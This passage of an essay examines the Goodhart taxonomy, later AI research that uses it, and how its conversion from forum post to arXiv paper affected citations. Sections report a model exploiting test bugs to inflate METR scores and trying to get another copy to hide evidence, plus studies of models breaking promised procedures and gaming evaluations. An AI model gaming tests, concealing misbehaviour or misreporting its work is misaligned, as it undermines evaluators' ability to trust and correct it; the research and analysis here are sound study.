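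The border with extremal Goodhart is harder to defend. In Garrabrant's example, strong optimisation lowers the goal only because of the circle. But heavy-tailed noise can produce a decline without a circle, so a rise followed by a fall doesn't show which mechanism caused it. The 2018 paper adds to the confusion because Manheim and Garrabrant count an unexpected noise distribution as model insufficiency, which is a kind of extremal Goodhart. A coach who wrongly assumes that luck is normally distributed would therefore have an extremal problem by the paper's definitions and a regressional one by the post's.

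Measuring again can often distinguish regressional from extremal Goodhart. If the player who scored 20 takes another trial, his expected score is 0.8, because his luck won't carry over. If a team selects by height and finds Robert Wadlow, a second measurement will give the same result, so the team has to watch him play to find out how good he is. A developer who suspects noise should look for a second proxy with independent errors, while one who suspects extremal Goodhart needs evidence about the goal itself from the region the policy has reached.

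### A fall without any noise

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found a different reason for the goal to rise and then fall. They worked with small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent crosses one square at a time, where they could calculate the true reward of any policy exactly. The proxy is a different reward function and contains no noise.

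Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies. If we treat the frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, a reward function is a direction, and the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides.

A walker wants to get as far as possible in a direction 30° east of north but can only measure how far east he has gone. He walks due east, and each kilometre takes him half a kilometre in the direction he wants. Then he reaches a wall that runs from north-west to south-east. The only way to get further east is to follow the wall south-east. Each kilometre along it takes him 0.71 km further east but sets him back 0.26 km in the direction he wants. If he had wanted to go somewhere between north-east and east, following the wall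 would not have set him back.

In the same way, optimising a proxy increases the true reward at first, as long as the angle between the two is less than 90°. When the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to change direction, and the true reward may start to fall. Each further edge forces another change of direction, which can also reduce the true reward. The risk is greater when the angle is large.

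Karwowski and colleagues tested this on four kinds of environment, using random pairs of true rewards and proxies at varying distances. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell after some point. The effect therefore doesn't require a carefully chosen example, but 19.3% is not an estimate of how often it happens in real systems, where neither the goals nor the proxies are random.

They also worked out a rule for when to stop if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in the best possible direction. The walker's angle is 60°, and sin 60° is 0.87. He gains one kilometre east per kilometre walked until he reaches the wall, and 0.71 after that, so he should stop at the wall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also stopped many runs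 that would have continued to improve. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. People also need to know something about the true reward before they can estimate a bound on the angle.

Karwowski and colleagues cite the taxonomy but don't assign their result to a category. Their result most resembles Garrabrant's circle, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal stays the same and the goal falls because the possibilities run out. It doesn't fit either of the taxonomy's two kinds of extremal Goodhart very well, because there is no change in regime and nobody has oversimplified a more complicated relationship.

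### A model that cheats on its tests

Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but that is no longer a safe assumption about newer models. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time.

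GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
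| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| A success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Part of the problem is a lack of long tasks, since only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The standard method's estimate of 11.3 hours is within the range of the tests, but it is still uncertain. The method misses any cheating that METR failed to detect, and it counts detected cheating as failure, even though the model might have solved the task honestly. METR relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI when it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

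This case partly fits the 2018 paper's definition of adversarial Goodhart. METR is the regulator, and it uses a metric (passing the tests) to stand for a goal (knowing what the model can do). The model is the agent, and it raises the metric by changing something that the test designers had assumed would stay fixed. This matches Manheim and Garrabrant's description of a normal cobra effect, except that their regulator also creates the incentive, and METR offered the model nothing. The incentive more likely came from OpenAI's training, if that rewarded the model for passing similar tests. In that case, the cobra effect happened during training, and METR encountered the resulting behavior.

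The definition also requires an agent with its own goals, and nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol has any in the relevant sense. METR believes that prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the behavior may not reflect a fixed aim. But the model reasoned about the test environment and knew a good deal about its own situation. It also comes much closer than the 2022 policies to actively manipulating the proxy, which is what Gao and colleagues meant by adversarial Goodhart.

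The model's misbehavior is less like the treacherous turn, because a system waiting for its chance would behave well under testing. METR took some comfort from how open the misbehavior was, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is itself a proxy, so a developer that keeps whichever version of a model gets caught least often selects for both honesty and concealment.

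METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### New uses of the old names

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model to detect reward hacking in records of AI agents at work. The records come from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark that sorts reward hacks into 11 categories by what the agent did to pass the check. Belenky and colleagues match these categories with the four variants of Goodhart's law and argue that the match is useful because each variant calls for a different remedy. They attribute the variants to Manheim and Garrabrant but define them differently.

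| Type | Original definition | Definition in Belenky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting by an imperfect proxy also selects for noise | The correlation weakens under optimisation |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship fails | Past some point, more optimisation makes the goal worse |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the relationship or bypasses the goal | Proxy and goal share a cause, which optimising the proxy doesn't affect |
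| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | An optimiser actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal |

Only the causal definition is close to Garrabrant's. The regressional one describes any Goodhart effect. In their example, an agent asked to make a program fast pursues speed so hard that nobody can maintain the result. This example involves no noise, and Garrabrant would more likely have called it extremal. Their extremal definition describes a result instead of a mechanism, so it would also cover the coach with heavy-tailed luck. Their adversarial definition no longer requires a second party, and in one of their examples the training signal is the adversary.

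Belenky and colleagues label two of the benchmark's categories extremal, one adversarial and one causal. By the original definitions, all four would be adversarial, because in every case an agent gets past a checker that someone else designed. The benchmark's creators had also prompted the agents to hack. Most of the cases would be causal as well, since the agent raises the score by bypassing the task. Krakovna and Kumar had the same trouble with adversarial cases in 2019. The labels also don't lead Belenky and colleagues to different remedies, although that was their reason for using them.

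They make a more promising suggestion for further work, which is to label every recorded hack with its Goodhart variant and with the flaw in the checker that allowed it. This would be close to the sorting exercise that grue_slinky had suggested. The label for the flaw would probably be more useful than the one for the variant, because it identifies what needs fixing.

Shin's preprint *The Compliance Gap* (2026) studied AI models that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. In one test, the user told a model to open 50 files one at a time. Six models from several companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had a compliance rate of zero in all 60 sessions with the basic instructions, usually after agreeing to the request. In a later experiment, removing the tools that allowed a shortcut raised the rate from zero to about 75%.

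Shin explains this with a theorem and calls it a case of regressional Goodhart. Suppose training rewards only the text a model writes, while the user also cares about what the model does. If a policy earns the highest possible reward and its actions vary, then another policy earns the same reward and serves the user better.

The proxy in this theorem contains no noise but leaves out part of the goal, as in the earlier example of a cleaning robot whose reward ignores how loud it is. Shin calls this sort of gap regressional, as Krakovna and Kumar had before. If the missing part varied independently of the reward, it could be treated as noise, but some models would then follow the procedure by chance. None did in 60 sessions, which suggests that something pushed them towards the shortcut, though the theorem doesn't identify what. The theorem shows that the reward fails to prevent broken promises.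 Shin concludes that they are inevitable, but a policy that always keeps its promises could also earn the highest reward.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from the older idea in economics that workers with several tasks neglect the ones their employer can't measure. In the paper's model, an evaluation covers only some aspects of quality, and an agent divides limited effort among all aspects, measured or not. The agent's choices depend partly on the evaluation and partly on the real goal.

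Suppose a task has two aspects that matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent who wanted the best overall result would divide 100 units of effort evenly. If the agent instead gives equal weight to the overall result and to an evaluation that covers only the first aspect, it spends 80 units on the first and 20 on the second. Measured quality rises from 7.1 to 8.9, but total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4.

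Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any training method. This follows quickly from their assumptions, one of which is that the evaluation always has some influence beyond the real goal. The mechanism is close to that of the walker at the wall, since effort is limited and the agent can only gain on the measured aspect by giving something up. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because tools interact. If every pair of tools adds an aspect of quality, 10 tools have at least 55 aspects and 20 tools have at least 210. An evaluator who covers four aspects per tool would cover at most 73% of the aspects with 10 tools and at most 38% with 20. These percentages treat all aspects as equally important, but an evaluator could start with the most important ones.

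Wang and Huang depart from the taxonomy by conjecturing that agents move from one regime to another as they become more capable. In the Goodhart regime, an agent games the evaluation as it stands. Beyond some level of capability, it would enter the Campbell regime and begin to degrade the evaluation itself. Wang and Huang connect this change with the treacherous turn.

The second name fits Campbell's own warning that pressure corrupts an indicator, but not the "Campbell model" in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper. In that model, the agent leaves the regulator's metric alone and benefits by choosing which options the regulator sees. The two regimes also don't correspond to any two of the four mechanisms, since both would count as adversarial.

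The behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the two regimes may overlap. The model gamed an evaluation when it exploited bugs in a test to raise its score. But OpenAI also told METR of incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehavior, which is closer to degrading an evaluation. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different responses. An evaluator can close loopholes in its tests or add more tests. If a model is hiding evidence, more tests of the same kind may not help, and the evaluator needs records that the model can't alter.

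## What publication as a paper contributed

Shin and Belenky and colleagues used names that Garrabrant had introduced in a forum post, but credited the paper he wrote with Manheim. The taxonomy may have spread for reasons other than its publication as a paper. Goodhart's law was already famous, MIRI promoted the paper, and research on reward models later gave people new reasons to cite it. Many of those who cite the paper may also have needed only what was already in the post.

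### How many works cite the paper

The paper's citation count depends heavily on who is counting. Manheim once reported 7 citations in its first year and 50 more after that. He seems to have used Google Scholar, a search engine that covers most kinds of scholarly writing, including preprints. Its totals are hard to turn into a history of when a paper was cited. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, collected such totals automatically for research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They noted that their method didn't show when the citations were made.

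RePEc, the economics index, has a much lower count, with six works that cite Manheim and Garrabrant. Manheim's own paper on metrics is from 2018, and the works by Braganza and by Gai and colleagues are from 2019. The other three, from 2021, 2024 and 2025, are a proposed standard for data about initiatives such as research projects, an article on machine learning in nuclear power plants, and a study by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner of economic growth when AI might cause human extinction.

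The *David Manheim : Citation Profile* page on CitEc, RePEc's citation service, showed seven citations in May 2026, and an earlier copy of the page showed five. RePEc counts only citations from works in its collection, which is mostly economics, so it leaves out the citation by Gao and colleagues, for example.

Indexes of papers also miss most forum posts, and alignment researchers do much of their writing on forums. The corpus behind *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) contains roughly 6,000 alignment texts, including 2,138 from the Alignment Forum and 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, but only 707 manuscripts (about 12%) from arXiv.

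On the forums, the post is still the usual reference. LessWrong's topic page, *Goodhart’s law*, credits the four kinds to the post, which has 237 points and 34 comments. The EA Forum's entry on the law recommends the post as further reading and doesn't mention the paper. Only a few people commented on the paper's LessWrong announcement, *New Paper Expanding on the Goodhart Taxonomy*.

### What people cite it for

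A citation count includes both works that build an argument on the four mechanisms and works that cite the paper only as a reference for Goodhart's law. A sample of seventeen citing works, five of them from 2026, gives a rough idea of the proportions. The sample isn't random and probably contains too many works that use the categories, because most of the seventeen turn up in searches for the paper's title, its authors or the names of its categories.

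Several of the newer works mention the paper only in passing. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) is about which models we could use to find out whether an AI that optimises a slightly wrong goal would cause human extinction. It cites Manheim and Garrabrant in one sentence as an example of earlier work on Goodhart's law in AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits them with describing variants of the law but doesn't list the variants there.

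*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites the taxonomy paper for Goodhart's law in general. The citation appears beside a reference to Goodhart, and both support a version of Strathern's sentence about measures that become targets. This case is more surprising because the 2026 paper is about AI systems that learn to exploit real regulations. The taxonomy paper is about a regulator and an agent who gets around the regulator's metric, so its adversarial subcategories might have been useful.

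*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists all four types and describes them as separating "benign proxy drift from optimization that seeks the gap". A few sentences later, it summarises this and other research as showing that the gap between proxy and goal comes from the proxy, not the optimiser's intent. Adversarial Goodhart depends on what another party wants, so this summary drops the distinction. Thomas and Uminsky also listed the four types in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), an early version of their paper.

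| What the work takes from the paper | Works in the sample |
|---|---|
| Goodhart's law in general, or the fact that it has variants | Manheim on metrics; Gai and colleagues; Braganza; Karwowski and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues; *Extinction Risks from AI*; *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*; *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* |
| A list of the four types | Thomas and Uminsky; *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* |
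| One or more types, used in the argument | Worley; Demski and Garrabrant; Gao and colleagues; Shin; Belenky and colleagues |
| The paper's subcategories or its models of them | Krakovna and Kumar; Manheim on failures among several agents |

Manheim or Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote three of the seventeen works. Of the other fourteen, seven name none of the types, two list them, and five use them. If a search is twice as likely to find works that name the types as works that don't, the true share that names them would be about a third, not half.

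Even works that use the names of the types don't always use the original definitions. Regressional Goodhart originally meant selection for noise, but Shin describes it as a correlation that breaks at the optimum, and Belenky and colleagues define it similarly.

The subcategories are most of what Manheim and Garrabrant added to the LessWrong post. Apart from Manheim, only Krakovna and Kumar used them in the sample, and they did so in a blog post. The others either didn't need the subcategories or, like Thomas and Uminsky, only mentioned that they exist. The subcategories may have helped readers who never cited them, but they can't explain many of the citations.

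Publication as a paper mostly made the taxonomy easier to cite. About half of the citing authors wanted a source for Goodhart's law, and most of the rest wanted the names of the four variants, which were already in the post.

### What the address is worth

On arXiv, Manheim and Garrabrant's paper has a permanent page with a DOI (a standard identifier for documents) and a reference that anyone can copy. arXiv also keeps all four versions, so a reader can check the exact text an earlier author cited. Garrabrant, by contrast, edited his post in place when readers suggested improvements.

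The identifier makes it easier for a reader or an index to recognise that citations with different dates refer to the same paper. Among works from 2026, Shin and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* date it to 2018, the year of its first version. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) date it to 2019, the year of its last version.

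Other services also pick up papers from arXiv. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this one under Garrabrant's name, and Fermat's Library, a website that publishes papers with margin notes, has an annotated copy.

People who survey the field also treat papers and posts differently. Riedel and Deibel set a very low standard of quality, which they said anything accepted by arXiv would meet. They included blog and forum posts only if they had become notable, and left all posts out of their counts because they couldn't cover them consistently. One purpose of their database was to help donors compare research organisations, so an organisation like MIRI would get more credit for the same idea if somebody turned it into a paper.

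Automated surveys can increase the advantage of being published as a paper. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used an AI model to read the 3,000 or so most clearly about safety. It acknowledged that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything else that isn't on arXiv. Even a post well known among researchers might never enter such a collection.

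The same thing happens outside AI research. A former consultant who summarized evidence for decision makers in industry and government recalled almost always excluding work that Google Scholar or a similar index didn't cover. A civil servant who relied on such a summary could have learned about the taxonomy from the paper, but almost certainly not from the post. This seems to be the best argument that turning the post into a paper mattered for policy readers, whose use of a paper would often leave no citation.

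#### Economists and the finance listing

Manheim and Garrabrant listed the paper mainly under artificial intelligence, and also under general finance and machine learning. The finance listing is probably why RePEc, an economics index, includes it. RePEc also announced the paper in its bulletins of new research, so it reached readers who would be unlikely to browse LessWrong.

Few economists seem to have looked at the paper on RePEc. LogEc's *Access Statistics for David Manheim*, which covers traffic through RePEc's services, shows 45 downloads and 92 abstract views in total, including 5 downloads and 20 views in the most recent twelve months. These figures don't include economists who found the paper on arXiv or through a search engine, but they make it unlikely that RePEc brought in many of the people who cite it.

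Manheim wrote his own paper on metrics in the same year, put Goodhart's name in the subtitle, and addressed it to people who design metrics for organisations and public policy. LogEc shows 85 abstract views for it, almost as many as for the taxonomy, but only 20 downloads. CitEc shows one citation for it and seven for the taxonomy. These numbers are small, and some authors may cite the 2023 version in *Patterns* instead, but the comparison suggests that a policy audience and a reference to a famous law are not enough to make a working paper widely cited.

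The taxonomy paper's abstract mentions economic regulation and public policy before AI. This may have made the paper seem suitable to cite in a report on banking rules or an article about scientific incentives, but neither Gai and colleagues nor Braganza used the four types.

#### The second author and the length

Manheim says he pushed for the post to become a paper. Without him that might not have happened, because Garrabrant had needed a prize to finish the post itself. The paper gives a MIRI email address for Garrabrant and a personal one for Manheim, who listed no affiliation, so Manheim didn't add the prestige of a second institution.

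Manheim also helped the paper by continuing to write about the subject. Of the seven works in the sample from 2018 and 2019, he wrote two and Garrabrant co-wrote one. These self-citations show that they found the paper useful for their later work, but not that it had reached anyone new.

Brevity is a less convincing explanation. The paper is ten pages long, and GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, estimates that the post takes ten minutes to read. Garrabrant's list at the top of *Goodhart Taxonomy* is shorter than either and contains everything that most citing authors used.

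### Posts that stayed posts

Alignment researchers cited work that stayed on forums and blogs as well as formal papers. Gao and colleagues cited Krakovna and Kumar's blog post alongside the taxonomy paper. Worley based an argument on Goodhart's curse, which Yudkowsky had explained in an Arbital article that never became a paper. Demski and Garrabrant credited the observation that optimisation amplifies small differences to a work by Garrabrant alone, evidently his 2018 LessWrong post "Optimization Amplifies".

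These authors could have cited *Goodhart Taxonomy* in the same way. But Demski and Garrabrant cited the paper for the four mechanisms, although their explanations were closer to the post and Garrabrant had written the post himself. Even he treated the formal version as the proper reference once it existed. The post would therefore probably have received some of the paper's citations if the paper had not been published.

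This makes the effect of the conversion hard to see in the citation totals. Suppose 57 works cite the paper, and 25 of them come from alignment researchers who would have been willing to cite the post. The conversion would then have gained at most 32 citations. The 25 is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real number. But the sample suggests that the people most willing to cite a forum post also use the taxonomy most. A financial regulator would probably not have cited LessWrong, but Gai and colleagues needed only a general reference and could have found many others for the same point.

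It is harder to tell whether publication as a paper mattered for Shin and Belenky and colleagues, who used the categories but changed some of the definitions. By 2026, a newcomer to reward hacking was perhaps more likely to learn of the categories from another paper's references than from LessWrong. If so, these researchers might have missed the categories if the post had not become a paper.

Comparisons between individual works can't show how much publication as a paper contributed. Krakovna and Kumar's post was a commentary on the taxonomy, so it was always likely to have a smaller audience. Yudkowsky was well known, but his article described only one kind of failure rather than a list of types that readers could apply.

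Putting a paper on arXiv doesn't guarantee that people will cite it. Manheim mentioned two other papers that he and others had developed from forum posts, a long report on modelling the risks of transformative AI and a shorter paper about why people work on agent foundations, the theory of how agents should reason and act. In the year after he put them on arXiv, he could find no citations to either in Google's index, while the taxonomy paper had received 7 in its first year.

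A larger comparison would have to account for selection. Suppose a forum has 100 posts, of which ten are useful enough to get 20 citations each in any format, and the other 90 will get 2 each. Authors can usually tell which posts are best, so they convert eight of the top ten into papers, along with eight of the others. The converted posts will average 11 citations and the rest about 2.4. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that conversion multiplies citations by more than four, although in this example it has no effect. Studies of whether preprints attract more citations have the same problem if authors are more likely to post their better work.

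The taxonomy was a very strong candidate to turn into a paper, because the post had already won a prize and impressed its readers before Manheim and Garrabrant wrote it up.

### Other reasons to cite it

The fame of Goodhart's law explains part of the paper's citation count. People who write about metrics or rewards are likely to mention the law and need a source for it. Goodhart's own paper is about British monetary policy, so an AI researcher may prefer to cite a recent paper with "Goodhart's Law" in its title and AI in its abstract. Half of the independent works in the sample seem to have cited the paper for roughly this reason. Another paper with the same title and a less useful classification might have received many of the same citations.

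The names also helped, because "regressional" and "adversarial" each suggest what goes wrong, and four types fit easily into a sentence in a related-work section. The paper's additional terms, such as "model insufficiency" and "non-causal cobra effect", are harder to remember, and few people have repeated them. But Garrabrant had already chosen the four names for the post, so they explain why the taxonomy succeeded more than why turning the post into a paper did.

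MIRI's promotion probably mattered less. MIRI announced the paper on 27 March 2018, the day the authors posted its second version, and mentioned it again in the April newsletter. Most of MIRI's readers could already have read the post. An announcement would also be expected to have most of its effect early, but only 7 of the first 57 citations came in the first year. MIRI may have brought the paper its first few readers, whose citations then led others to it.

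The growth of training on human feedback better explains the later citations. It made reward models common, and Gao and colleagues then used the taxonomy to interpret what happens when developers optimise against them too hard. Later authors often cite the two papers together. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* refer to both in the same discussion, and Majka and El-Mhamdi include both in their references. We would expect this if Gao and colleagues had introduced new readers to the taxonomy.

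It is weak evidence, however, because papers on reward hacking now tend to cite everything well known on the subject. The relevant passage of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* cites fourteen works in two sentences. Once a paper is on such a list, authors can easily copy the reference without reading the paper.

The same habit makes citation counts less informative everywhere. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, an analysis of more than 120 million papers, concludes that citation-based measures are losing validity as the number of papers grows, reference lists get longer and authors cite themselves. The taxonomy paper would therefore have gained citations over the years even if interest in it had stayed the same.

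Converting the post into a paper may also have contributed. When Gao and colleagues wanted a classification of Goodhart effects in 2022, they could cite a formal paper, and later authors could copy a standard reference. A post could have been cited too, as Krakovna and Kumar's was, but later authors might have found the reference harder to reuse, since literature searches and reference managers work better with papers.

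### Should more forum posts go on arXiv?

Manheim thought the extra exposure had been very worthwhile, and he encouraged other alignment researchers to convert their posts. Supporters of the idea argued that arXiv papers are easier to find and more acceptable to cite at machine learning conferences. They added that researchers from other communities might judge the content more fairly if it didn't come from a forum they considered strange. In their view, alignment research had become needlessly separate from the rest of machine learning, partly because people can't build on work they never come across.

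Manheim estimated that turning the taxonomy into a paper took about a hundred hours. He, Garrabrant and several people who helped with editing and proofreading spent this time extending the post, drawing diagrams, typesetting the text and polishing it. The discussion around the post had probably taken another fifty hours.

The paper on agent foundations took much longer to produce than the post it was based on. Manheim's co-author had spent perhaps 20 hours writing the post, not counting the earlier reading and thinking. Converting it into a paper took the co-author another 89 hours and Manheim between 20 and 60. Manheim thought the added text, figures and citations improved the work, but he saw no such value in the more scholarly style or the time they spent adjusting page margins.

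Whether those hundred hours would be better spent on new ideas depends on who does the work. Garrabrant thought he was better at producing ideas than at writing them up, so it made sense for somebody else to do most of the writing. An author without such a partner gives up more time for new ideas. Authors can also pay for part of the work, and one researcher was paying about $200 to have a post typeset. But that covers only the formatting, and most of Manheim's hundred hours seem to have gone into other work.

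One commenter suggested that posts that took less than 300 hours of work should usually stay off arXiv, because the moderators would lose patience with people who uploaded half-formed ideas. But hours are a poor proxy for quality, and this limit might have excluded the taxonomy, one of the most successful conversions of a post into a paper. Manheim thought that the specific work on the post had taken well under 300 hours, although he and Garrabrant had spent much longer thinking about the subject.

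Authors can't always count on getting a paper accepted, either. One contributor to the discussion had put 28 papers on arXiv without a problem, and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. But arXiv rejected a LessWrong post on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. arXiv said it rejected the submission because it was a blog post, although one of its moderators had apparently liked the research. The author had the post typeset properly and resubmitted it, but arXiv rejected it again without an explanation.

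Other researchers thought science should move in the opposite direction. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post in favor of academic publication, one reader argued that forum publication has the benefits of peer review without its main disadvantages. Everyone can read and learn from the comments on a post, whereas experts discuss a journal article in private. Another commenter, who had moved to LessWrong from neuroscience, complained that peer review greatly slows the exchange of ideas.

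These objections hardly apply to what Manheim and Garrabrant did, though they are good objections to replacing forums with journals. arXiv doesn't require peer review, and the paper appeared about ten weeks after the post. The post stayed online, and people continued to comment on it. Manheim and Garrabrant lost time, but readers had both an open discussion and a citable document.

Acceptance by arXiv is weak evidence that a paper is right. Manheim regretted another of his arXiv papers, on "dynamic safety envelopes", which the moderators had accepted without difficulty. He described it as poorly researched, and he hadn't known that other people's work, including some by Paul Christiano, had already superseded it.

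Citations don't show that anyone has checked a paper. Riedel and Deibel call them at best "a measure of the amount of discussion about a paper", which is a poor guide to its importance. The taxonomy paper's claim about the correlation in its Campbell model is wrong unless the noise averages zero. Only Manheim used that model in the sample, so the other authors had no particular reason to work through it. They mostly cited the paper for the law or the four names, neither of which depends on the equations.

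Some researchers tested part of the taxonomy. Gao and colleagues compared their measurements with what regressional Goodhart predicts under normal noise, and others later worked out what happens when the noise is not normal. But most of the close reading happened on forums, in the comments on the post and in what Ben Pace and grue_slinky later wrote about it. Hardly any of this discussion appears in a citation index, and someone who knows the taxonomy only from the paper would not learn that it happened.
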